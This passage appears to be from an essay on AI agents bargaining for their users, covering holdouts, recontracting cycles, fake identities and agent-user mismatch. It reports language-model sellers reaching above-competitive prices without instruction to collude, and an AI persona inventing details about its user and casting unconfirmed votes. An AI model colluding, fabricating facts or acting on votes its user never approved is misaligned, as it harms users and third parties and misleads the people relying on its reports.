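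Agents may make holdouts worse. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people usually want to finish negotiating because their time is valuable, whereas an agent is limited mainly by computing power and can keep going much longer. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that language models acting as sellers arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Agents bargaining for users might likewise learn to demand more than their users would lose.

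Bargaining can also fail to settle when a change needs less than unanimity. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes endless recontracting, in which someone left out of an agreement can always offer one of its members a better deal. Suppose any two of three groups can pass a change and divide a gain of 3. If A and B take 1.5 each, C can offer A 2 and keep 1. B, now left out, can then offer C 1.5. AI agents could cycle through these offers faster than people. A unanimity rule stops the cycle because no two groups can make a deal without the third, but it again lets any group hold out for a larger share. Coase said that such examples had not changed his views.

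A bargain can also leave out people it harms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers workers whose agents negotiate with employers that want to automate their jobs. In its model, when a firm automates, workers have less to spend at every other firm. A worker's agent can win severance pay from the employer, but the employer still has no reason to consider most of the harm to other firms. If eight out of ten firms coordinated, they would still ignore 20 percent of the lost spending, and each would gain by breaking the agreement. The paper concludes that free negotiation would not solve the problem. Similarly, if agents negotiated an AI system's behavior only on behalf of its users, they would leave out a non-user whom one of the users wants to harm.

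Payments also give people a reason to create fake identities, since someone who opens 100 accounts could collect compensation 100 times. Shahidi and colleagues expect fake identities to become harder to detect as agents act more like humans. Proof that each account belongs to a different person would help, but many people would have to adopt it. Shahidi and colleagues also note that a platform may supply the agent its customers use and steer it toward the platform's interests. If an AI developer supplied its users' agents, it would be on both sides of the negotiation.

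Krier accepts that bargaining needs an agreed starting point. He would begin with existing legal rights, leave changes in those rights to democratic politics, and provide public support for people who can't afford a good agent. This is reasonable for noise or pollution, where courts have built up rules over centuries, but few such rules cover what an AI user is entitled to when a model changes.

An agent's agreement may also differ from its user's. In the California village, AI personas representing residents divided $10,000 of community money among proposals, and the residents did not confirm the final allocation before it was recorded. One early tester found that an agent had invented details about them. One owner said their persona had voted much as they would have, but another had to correct a vote. A unanimity rule that accepted such votes could record everyone's consent to a change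 that some of them had never heard of. Asking each person to confirm would prevent this, but bargaining would again take as long as people need to decide.
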